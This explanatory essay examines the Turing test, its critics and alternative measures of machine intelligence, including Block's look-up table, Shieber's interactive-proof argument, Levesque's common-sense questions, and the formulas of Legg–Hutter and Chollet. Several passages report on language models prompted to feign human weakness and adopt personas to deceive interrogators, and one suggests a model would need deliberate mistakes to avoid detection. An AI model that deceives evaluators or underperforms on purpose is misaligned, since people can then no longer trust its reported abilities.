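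Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, found a moderate overlap between people's and models' associations to emotional words, though the models were more predictable and tended to amplify the emotion. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), people's associations covered a wider vocabulary than any model's. However, *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can invent words whose meanings people can guess, which suggests some sensitivity to how words sound. Rodriguez and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which associations collected from models helped to predict how quickly people recognise words. French had thought a machine could hardly get such information without living a human life.

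So French's third premise is false if it means that a machine without a human life cannot give typical answers, because writing records enough of human life for models to learn many of the associations. The studies of invented words and word variety give some support to a weaker version, that a well-prepared interrogator with many questions could still find differences.

French's strongest argument is still the one about the human body. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) conceded that vast quantities of data would let computers answer questions that would have defeated them ten years earlier. But he gave an example of a question that seems to need hands to answer. If you put your palms together, fold the two middle fingers down until their knuckles touch, and try to separate each pair of opposite fingers in turn, the ring fingers won't move apart. A machine could read about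 this, including in French's article, but he pointed out that there are thousands of other such facts. An interrogator can look for one that nobody has written down. A model might still work out the answer from anatomy, as a doctor could, but it couldn't try the movement itself.

French concluded in 2012 that machines should stop pretending to be human. He would be content with one that told him, "I can't pass a Turing Test, but so what?", and then talked well about poetry or the financial crisis. He named discovering publishable mathematical theorems as one of the next great challenges for computers. Computers have since met that challenge, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among the open problems that AI agents have solved.

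### Too good at physics

Chandra and colleagues' experiment shows how a machine's competence can reveal that it is not human. They collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts across theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. In one problem, about black holes, an author of the paper it builds on took about a day to adapt the earlier calculation. The AI agents got the problem and some tools, but no hints.

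OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found the errors were in the experts' solutions. The one problem it missed with web search was to find the equation behind a given curve, and none of the five agents tested could do this.

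Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the collection. If a witness solved one problem from each of five distant fields in the collection, an interrogator could therefore be nearly certain it was a machine. To avoid detection, Astra would have to claim not to know the answers or make deliberate mistakes, as Turing's machine does in arithmetic.

A correct solution to one of these problems is good evidence that the witness can reason about physics, because nobody had published the answers and examiners accept adapting a method correctly to a new case as evidence of understanding in a graduate student. The skill may still be specialised. Chandra and colleagues describe the set as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to new cases, and conclude from the scores without web access that the models have memorised much of the literature.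 They also find current agents poor at choosing interesting questions or switching to an easier one when stuck, so physicists still have to set the direction. Correct solutions to five problems from different fields are overwhelming evidence that the witness isn't human, and in the imitation game only this affects the verdict, not the evidence that the witness can reason.

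## Whether stricter questioning would repair the test

An interrogator can learn a lot about a witness's abilities by setting research problems in physics, but hardly any do. Defenders of the Turing test think this explains most of the passes critics complain about. On their view, the criticism applies to short chats with casual judges, and the remedy is to ask harder questions for longer.

Experimenters can check whether machines pass by feigning weakness in front of undemanding judges. If so, the machines should start to fail as the questioning gets stricter.

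### A few questions and a vast store of ability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case for hard questions in a 1985 essay on whether machines can think. He thought the test was already strong enough as Turing conceived it, and Shieber quotes his line "I defy anyone to improve upon it." Dennett argued that because a conversation can turn to any subject, a few questions can sample a vast range of knowledge and skill, and a witness that doesn't know which questions are coming has to be ready for all of them. He concluded that anything able to win an unrestricted imitation game could also do indefinitely many other things that clearly require intelligence.

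Dennett compared this with a mock test for great cities. A city passes if, on a day chosen at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these makes a city great, but a place that offers them all almost certainly offers thousands of other things. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt, but Dennett couldn't imagine why it would want to.

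People who build chatbots have reasons to cheat, including prize money and publicity, so the argument depends on cheating being too difficult. An examiner can judge a student's grasp of a whole syllabus from five questions because the student loses marks for each one they can't answer. If "I was never any good at that" earned as many marks as a correct answer, the examiner would learn very little from five questions. Critics of the Turing test think interrogators treat excuses in roughly this way, because real people plead ignorance too. An interrogator who refuses to accept excuses can still learn a great deal from a few well-chosen questions, but Turing's rules don't require interrogators to do so.

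Neufeld and Finnestad, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among those who still endorse the test, think open-ended conversation is what makes the test hard. They were answering the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who objects that the test relies on deception. In their account, two people who talk gradually build an understanding good enough for their purpose, and they repair it when it fails. If a witness writes that they cut a hole in the wall for a new window but it was too big, the interrogator can ask whether the hole or the window was too big, and then what the witness did about it. A program that keeps changing the subject, as Eugene Goostman did, can't take part in this, and anyone who needed an answer from it would soon lose patience.

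Neufeld and Finnestad also separate two kinds of deception. Turing allowed the machine to pause or misspell words to hide that it is a machine, but he never suggested tricks to hide a lack of intelligence. The distinction is a good one, because GPT-4.5 withholds information it could give when it plays a 19-year-old with little general knowledge, whereas Eugene's excuses hid that the program had almost no information to give. But both can type the same sentence, and the interrogator can only tell them apart by asking follow-up questions. Each witness in Jones and Bergen's games gave only about four replies, which left little room for such questions. The defence therefore needs longer games and interrogators who use the time well.

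### Games with no time limit

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They also ran the game between a man and a woman that Turing used as his standard, so they could compare the machine with that rather than with chance.

Students and staff at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand played 37 valid games of each kind, and each person took part in only one game. The interrogator sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness. After practising on a dummy chatbot, they chatted with the witnesses for as long as they liked. In the machine game, they gave their verdict by sticking a "COMPUTER" note on one laptop and a "HUMAN" note on the other.

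Interrogators identified OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, so the machine won 3% of the time. The men who pretended to be women fooled the interrogator in 21 of 37 games, or 57%, so the machine failed by Turing's standard.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other experimenters found that models passed. Their own results give this little support. Interrogators took about 14 minutes on average in the machine game, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy, and the few who decided within five minutes were all correct. This evidence is also weak, because people who decide quickly may have spotted something obvious, and a single wrong verdict is too few to show what causes errors. But the suggestion also fits poorly with an earlier experiment they describe, in which interrogators had only seven minutes and still picked out ChatGPT-4 in nine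 games out of ten.

The interrogators also had no special expertise. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people in the computer science and philosophy departments from the machine game because Turing had said in 1952 that jurors should not be expert about machines. Requiring expert judges would make the test stricter than the one Turing proposed.

The experimenters told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and to feign weakness by delaying its answers and making frequent grammatical errors. They also told it to use formal language and at most two sentences per answer. A student who writes formally but keeps making grammatical errors is an odder character than Jones and Bergen's bored 19-year-old. The result is some evidence that copying human weakness convincingly is harder than critics suppose, but it may only show that the experimenters gave the machine an unconvincing persona.

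### The same model in two formats

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested one small language model in an easy format and a stricter one. In the easy format, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the stricter format, the participant talked to a human and an AI side by side for five minutes. A short quiz filtered out people who hadn't read the instructions, and the participant and the human witness each earned a dollar instead of 50 cents if the participant chose correctly.

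| Model's instructions | Correct in the easy format | Correct in the stricter format |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 68% (28 of 41) | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Persona | 44% (18 of 41) | 71% (22 of 31) |

Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points with or without the persona, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But Rahimov and colleagues changed the length, the side-by-side comparison, the quiz and the pay at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. In the easy format, the partner was always an AI, so accuracy is the share of participants who answered "AI". A suspicious person would therefore score well without noticing anything.

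The persona called for typing errors, hesitation, occasional changes of mind, and some slang. The stricter format made the model easier to identify as a machine, but feigning weakness in this way still raised its win rate from 7% to 29%. That is a respectable score for the model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has several hundred times fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) than the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen tested.

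The bonus didn't make people ask hard questions, either. In the stricter games with the persona, the most common topic was the weather, which came up in 11 of 31 conversations. Participants who tried rarer subjects, such as humour or logic, did somewhat better, but only about half a dozen people did so.

These experiments look hard to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, in which two models passed.

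| Games | Machine and its instructions | Interrogators | Time | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canterbury | GPT-4-Turbo, as a formal student who makes errors | Students and staff, in person | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | 3% |
| Jones and Bergen's longer games | GPT-5 with a persona | Paid online participants | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen's longer games | LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | Paid online participants | 15 minutes | 56% |
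| Stricter format with a bonus | Llama 3.2 1B with a persona | Paid online participants, after a quiz | 5 minutes | 29% |

The length of the games explains little of the gap, since the Canterbury games lasted about as long as the ones GPT-5 won. The model and its instructions probably explain much more, as they did in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

The judges may matter as well. Each Canterbury interrogator played one game in one role, while participants in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games played eight rounds and switched between interrogator and witness. Rahimov and colleagues think this may have confused them, and note that about a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which suggests that some interrogators weren't trying very hard. Testing whether the judges made a difference would require putting the same model, with the same persona, in front of both kinds of judge.

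### Two hours with each witness

Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass by 2029 sets much stricter terms than any of these experiments. He made it in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who bet that no machine would. Three judges each interview four witnesses by text, one machine and three people, and spend two hours with each witness. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games left about two and a half minutes per witness, so each interview in the bet would last about 48 times as long.

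The machine has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four witnesses from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people. This second condition depends partly on chance, because even a perfect imitator, which would leave the judges ranking the witnesses at random, would meet it only about 56% of the time.

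Two hours would be far more than enough to expose Eugene, and would let a judge follow up on anything a witness said. But the terms allow witnesses to lie about themselves, so they could still adopt a persona, and a judge who spends two hours on small talk may learn little more than one who spends five minutes on it.

### Block's table of conversations

Longer games and better judges make a lucky pass less likely, but Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that passing even an ideal version of the test would not guarantee intelligence.

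Block first repairs the test on his opponents' behalf. Human judges are too easy to fool, and they may also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore removes the judge and defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". He calls this the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. An intelligent being that acts stupid still has this capacity, so the definition counts it as intelligent. The definition also seems to rule out feigned intelligence, because it is hard to see how anything unintelligent could keep up a perfect pretence on every subject.

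Block then describes a machine that manages it.

1. Programmers fix the length of the test, say an hour, and list every string of sentences that someone could type in that time. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite.
2. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and decide what she would say.
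3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

This look-up table machine is intelligent by the neo-Turing definition, because it has a sensible reply ready for anything. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings, and if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Jones plays brilliantly in both games, but this is no evidence that he is good at chess.

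Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. He thinks intelligent beings need not process information as people do, and he would count Martians with quite different mechanisms as intelligent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether Block's machine lacks intelligence, since it does process information, however inefficiently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner workings. If so, something in its replies must reveal the lack. An obvious test is to ask about today's news, because no table written last year could cover it. Block answers that the programmers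 could have the machine imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. So even an ideal machine may need a persona that excuses its ignorance.

### How large the table would be

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, because earlier letters make the next one fairly predictable. A bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so there are roughly 2ⁿ ordinary messages of n characters. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could type up to 300 characters at a time, which allows

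2³⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

possible messages. After four messages from the interrogator, the table needs a reply for each of

2⁴ˣ³⁰⁰ = 2¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁶¹

conversations. (Only the interrogator's messages multiply the table, since the programmers need to store just one reply to each.) Physicists estimate that the observable universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits.

Different assumptions change the table's size enormously without making it any more practical. Block guessed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The computer scientist Drew McDermott calculated that a table for 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries. Even if the interrogator's messages averaged only 40 characters, four of them would allow about 10⁴⁸ conversations, or roughly one for every hundred atoms in the Earth.

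Block replies that the size of his machine doesn't matter, because the machine only has to be logically possible. But he also suggests a smaller machine, which bears on the criticism about human weakness. His table never makes a mistake, whereas real people misread sentences, get bored, ramble, or complain about the test. He suggests that a fairly small table combined with tricks like ELIZA's might be enough to do as well as most people.

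By a rough estimate, evasive replies could shrink the table from 10³⁶¹ entries to 10¹². Suppose the programmers write replies to the 1,000 likeliest messages at each turn, and the machine answers everything else with one evasive remark. After four turns the table has about 1,000⁴ = 10¹² replies, which would fit on a few hard disks. One person writing a reply every second would need about 30,000 years to finish, though the programmers could copy many of the replies from recorded conversations.

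In *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), McDermott rules out mixtures of this kind, insisting that the table must cover everything and not depend on a vaguely imagined set of tricks. This rule is fair for Block's logical argument, but an interrogator in a real contest can enforce it only by asking questions outside the thousand most likely and rejecting evasions.

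### What a long pass can prove

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, so he looks at what passing the test would prove about machines that could actually exist. He borrows from theoretical computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one person convinces another of a claim by answering unpredictable questions.

Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of points and lines have different shapes, and Victoria has no practical way of checking. She secretly picks one network, shuffles its points so that it looks new, and asks Peter which one it came from. Peter can work out the answer if the shapes differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both and he can only guess. If he is bluffing, he passes one round half the time but 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts. By adding rounds, Victoria can make her risk of error as small as she likes,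 though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber treats a series of Turing tests in the same way. For illustration, he counts a witness as having a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Interrogators choose k conversations at random, and the witness replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. The probability that a witness without the capacity would do this well is less than

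e^(−k/16),

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Interrogators can therefore draw conclusions about conversations that nobody has held.

This is a serious problem for a machine that relies on memory. It needs very little storage for the conversations that interrogators actually have with it. To handle half of all possible conversations, though, it would need half of the full table, and beyond a certain length the universe has no room for that. Shieber calculates this critical length from the storage available:

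critical length in characters ≈ log₂(storage in bits).

If the universe could hold 10²⁰⁰ bits, a deliberately generous figure, the critical length would be about 670 characters, less than a minute of speech. With 10¹²⁰ bits, it would be about 400 characters. Even if the generous figure were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the critical length would be about 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes of speech. Block had suggested that his machine's tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber answers that the limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

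In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for communication time. A machine has to fetch its reply before the interrogator loses patience, and no signal travels faster than light, so it can only use storage close enough to reach in that time. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he says that a memorising machine could therefore pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

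The same formula applies to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, so the critical length is only about 43 characters. If the model can talk sensibly for 15 minutes about whatever an interrogator brings up, it must use some compact and general method rather than looking up a stored reply to each possible conversation.

The argument assumes that interrogators ask a wide and unpredictable range of questions. Shieber compares a test without such questioning to a "cooked demo", in which a presenter sticks to questions that the program can handle, and onlookers can't see anything wrong. Interrogators who mostly ask about jobs and the weather come close to doing the same by accident, and the small table of 1,000 likely messages might do quite well against them. Stricter questioning would help here, because a few odd questions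 in a row would expose that machine.

Stricter questioning helps less against a machine that evades questions without memorising anything. Shieber uses "sensible" for whatever standard of humanlike conversation the judge applies, so his argument establishes a general capacity to meet that standard. He claims only to have refuted Block's objection, not to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that ruling out look-up tables doesn't rule out every other way of merely simulating intelligence.

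ELIZA can reply to any message, and Block describes a version only two hundred lines long, so it hasn't memorised every conversation. It usually fails because interrogators reject its replies. If a persona persuaded them to accept those replies as sensible, ELIZA would meet Shieber's conditions, and a longer game would only show that it could keep evading questions.

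## Handling unusual situations as the mark of intelligence

Many critics of the Turing test think intelligence consists largely in coping with the unexpected, an idea about three centuries older than the test. They want something like a test that gives credit only for dealing well with problems nobody had prepared the machine for, so that evasion would be useless.

### Descartes's second test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes offered two ways to tell a person from a machine built to look like one. The first, a test of language, resembles Turing's game. Descartes could imagine a machine that cried out when someone touched it in a certain place, but not one that could answer whatever anybody said to it.

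Descartes's second test concerns action. He argued that a machine might do some things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from understanding. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives his reason in translation: "reason is a universal instrument which is of service in all situations", whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" (impossible for practical purposes) to give a machine enough arrangements for every situation in life.

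Descartes made the same argument about animals. Some of them beat people at particular tasks but show no skill at others. If beating us at some tasks proved that animals had minds, he argued, they would have more mind than we do and would be better at everything. He compared them to a clock, which has no mind but measures time more accurately than any person can.

Shieber's argument against the look-up table machine is similar, since a machine that needs a separate provision for each case will run out of room. But Shieber concluded only that a machine that converses like a human must use some general method, while Descartes doubted that any machine could have one. Descartes did not have the concept of a general-purpose computer. As Turing explained in 1950, one digital computer can do the work of any other if it has the right program, so a new task requires new instructions but no new parts.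 But someone must still supply the instructions, unless the machine can work out for itself what to do.

Scholars usually read Descartes as claiming that machines could never imitate some kinds of human behaviour, and criticise him for underestimating machines. *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* disputes this reading of his two tests. On either reading, his advice to look at where a machine fails as well as where it excels still seems good.

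### Overriding a habit

In *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence*, the philosopher Susan Sterrett (2000) finds a test of flexibility in Turing's own article. She argues that Turing described two tests and wrongly presented them as equivalent. In the familiar one, a machine tries to pass for a human being. In the one Sterrett prefers, a man plays against a woman and tries to pass for a woman himself, a machine then takes his place, and the experimenter compares how often each succeeds.

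A man imitating a woman will probably give himself away if he answers from habit. He has to notice the reply he would naturally give, hold it back, and work out what a woman might say instead. In the abstract that the Diversity Reading List reprints, Sterrett says the test relies on resourcefulness and "a critical attitude to one's habitual responses". The machine is measured against the man's results, but it does not have to resemble him and could do better than he does. Making typing errors would help it little, since they do not make a witness seem more like a woman.

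In the Canterbury experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, the men won 57% of games, which provides a benchmark for machines. But in the machine's games the interrogator had to identify the computer, so the experiment didn't measure how well GPT-4-Turbo would have passed for a woman.

Sterrett's reading of Turing is disputable. According to the reference article *Turing test*, Huma Shah, who helped run the event where Eugene Goostman competed, argues that Turing described the man-and-woman game only to introduce the game with a machine. Whatever Turing intended, Sterrett's test has a weakness, because a witness can do well with stereotypes, such as a remark about shingled hair, without much resourcefulness.

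In the persona experiments, GPT-4.5 in a sense overrode its habits when it played a bored teenager, but the people who wrote the prompt had chosen which habits it should drop. To meet Sterrett's standard, a machine would have to notice for itself which of its habits revealed that it was not human.

### Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?

Hector Levesque's main complaint is that the Turing test rewards deception. In his 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, he argued that a machine taking the test has to dodge questions or invent a false identity, and that neither is much evidence of intelligence. He wanted questions that a machine could not answer well with a simple trick. His best-known example is whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase.

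Almost nobody has thought about whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, but most people can answer within seconds. A steeplechase is a race over fences, and the fences for horses are more than a metre high. A crocodile has short legs and a long, heavy body, so it could not jump them. People reach this answer by combining two familiar facts that they rarely have reason to put together.

A program could also get the right answer by searching a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, finding none, and concluding from the lack of records that they can't run them. An interrogator can expose this trick by asking the same question about a gazelle. No gazelle has entered a steeplechase either, so the program would again answer no, but gazelles are excellent jumpers and one could probably clear the fences. Asking about a horse wouldn't expose the trick, because the trick and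 reasoning would both lead to yes.

In his 2017 book, as quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, Levesque says that "we had better understand the difference between making it and faking it". An interrogator can't tell from a single right answer whether a machine reasoned or used a trick. The interrogator needs a question for which the trick and the reasoning lead to different answers, so it helps to know which tricks are available.

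Levesque later described more fully what a machine that relies on tricks lacks. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. People spend most of the day in routines that need little thought, such as brushing their teeth or driving to work. When something odd interrupts a routine, they first use past experience to find a quick explanation or a sensible next step, and turn to slower analysis only if that fails. The description of Levesque's book gives a washed-out bridge and a barista who has run out of soy milk as examples of such interruptions.

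On this account, knowing many obvious facts is not enough. Brachman and Levesque compare programs that draw conclusions from facts on request to calculators, because the user decides what to ask and why it matters. A good answer to the crocodile question likewise shows that the machine can combine facts when asked, but it doesn't show that the machine would notice by itself that the bridge was out and change its plans.

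### The long tail

Levesque argues that unusual situations are individually rare but important when taken together, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. If 10,000 kinds of unusual event each occur once in a million occasions, one occasion in a hundred is unusual, and preparing for any one kind hardly helps.

*Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), extracted in Nautilus, illustrates the danger with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers. Most are tiny, but a thousand of them are 100 trillion each. Someone who doesn't know about the large numbers tries to estimate the average by drawing at random, and the first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1.

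| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| Just over 1 billion | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

After nearly a billion draws, the estimate has long been steady at about 10,000 but is still wrong by a factor of ten. Levesque then supposes that each number is the yearly death toll from a new technology meant to replace something that kills 36,000 people a year. In a typical year the new technology would kill hardly anyone, but on average it would be almost three times as deadly as what it replaced.

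He admits that the example is extreme, but it gives a reason to distrust small talk as a test, because an interrogator who asks about jobs and the weather is asking almost entirely about common cases. Even if one question in a hundred were unusual, a game with four questions would include an unusual one only about 4% of the time. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right more often when they typed something strange.

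The example is weaker as an argument about what machines can learn. Someone who only averages past draws can't anticipate a number unlike any of them, but a system that has learnt how fences and legs work can answer questions about an animal it has never considered. Whether a system has learnt such things has to be tested, because it can't be inferred from the size of the training data.

### Changing the test without warning

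Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about incentives. *The flawed Turing test* (Armstrong, 2013) starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Armstrong imagines a school inspector who is impressed by 14-year-olds' answers to questions about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart. The inspector then learns that the head teacher expected these questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. The pupils do have some ability, but the inspector no longer knows how good their general education is.

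Armstrong thought the Turing test's fame made it a less reliable test of intelligence. If a machine built to track rats across a city happened to pass, that would be strong evidence of intelligence. But he expected the first machines to pass to be ones built for that purpose, and he was willing to bet that they would not be intelligent. They would be "super-chatterbots" whose plans sounded good but failed. He proposed making up many variations on the test, keeping them secret, and confronting machines with conditions their designers had not planned for.

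Armstrong's prediction was partly wrong. OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 to win imitation games, and it could do much more than chat. By Armstrong's reasoning, this makes its pass better evidence of intelligence than a pass by Eugene Goostman would have been. But unlike the rat-tracking machine, GPT-4.5 had been trained to continue human writing, which is close to what the test requires, and Jones and Bergen had picked the most successful of five prompts.

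Readers of Armstrong's essay reasonably objected that Turing's interrogator can already ask anything. Suggestions in the discussion went beyond questions and included demanding a video on a chosen theme, offering a bet with real money, and extending the deadline without notice. One reader pointed out that many people would fail too. For example, a person who cannot speak, picked at random from the street and told to download voice software, might not convince anyone. Another complained about a "Turing Test of the gaps", in which critics move on to music once machines can chat, and to calculus once they can compose.

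One answer in the discussion was to test a chatbot on calculus, a music program on conversation and a calculus program on composing music. This is a principle rather than a retreat, since it always tests a system outside the skill its makers trained. It works less well for a system trained on nearly everything.

### A score over every possible environment

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to express flexibility as a formula. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to its actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses the number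 of heads. An agent that noticed the coins were biased would change its guess.

Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
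- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only three environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
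| Simple | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complex game | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.078 |

The specialist scores about 80 times less than the all-rounder, even though it plays the complex game perfectly. Legg and Hutter make this point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. They rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

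They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and intelligence tests count that as correct, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. Any sensible player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. They conclude that a single success can come from stupidity, so a measure of intelligence has to reward the choices that usually work. Winning an imitation game through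 ignorance is a somewhat similar kind of success.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that this makes a practical test hard to build. The scores also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

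The weighting also fits Levesque's concerns badly. Describing a world with crocodiles, racecourses and washed-out bridges takes a very long program, so each such world gets almost no weight. Legg and Hutter are unsure whether a human would score much higher than some learning programs.

### Intelligence as learning from little

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance, even across many tasks, is the wrong measure of intelligence, because engineers can produce skill by building in knowledge of a task or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

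Chollet explains that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess. The player must have learnt it with a general ability that could also be applied to other tasks. A chess program may have acquired its skill in another way, so its skill is not good evidence of intelligence. Interrogators who assume that a fluent witness must be intelligent may be making a similar mistake.

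Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × D / (P + E)],

where the sum covers every course of training C that brings the system up to the required skill. The table explains the symbols and compares two systems that reach the same skill after different amounts of practice. The numbers are invented.

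| Symbol | Meaning | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | How much we value the task | 1 | 1 |
| θ | The skill required | 1 | 1 |
| p(C) | Probability that training takes this course | 1 | 1 |
| D | Difficulty of generalising: the share of a good solution that training and built-in knowledge leave the system to work out | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | Prior knowledge: the share of the solution already built in | 0.3 | 0.3 |
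| E | Experience: relevant information offered in training that the system had not yet absorbed | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| | Intelligence on this task | 1.0 | about 0.2 |

Suppose each practice session provides 0.02 of the solution. The fast learner needs 10 sessions and the slow learner needs 100, because it has to meet the same information repeatedly before absorbing it. They end up performing equally well, and an interrogator who saw only their performance could not tell them apart. The fast learner still scores nearly five times as high on Chollet's measure of intelligence. A program whose designers had built in the whole solution would score close to zero, because D would be close to zero.

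Legg and Hutter would still call that program intelligent if it did well in enough environments, however it did so, and they say the same about Block's look-up table. Their measure favours quick learners, because an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards, but it doesn't penalise knowledge an agent already has.

Which measure is better depends on what we want to predict. If we have tested a system on its present job, its history hardly matters for predicting how well it will do that job. But the amount of preparation behind its present skill is important evidence of how it will cope with a job nobody has thought of. The drawback of Chollet's measure is that it is not purely behavioural, because the examiner has to know what the designers built in and how much practice the system had.

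Chollet says that his definition is meant to be useful and that others may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems right. A judge who learns new software slowly may still be very wise about the law, and most people would call this a kind of intelligence.

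### Unusual for whom?

A situation can be new to the judge, to the designers or to the system, and these don't always go together.

| Situation | New to the judge? | New to the designers? | New to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd remark to Block's look-up table machine | Possibly | No, they wrote the reply | No, it stores the reply |
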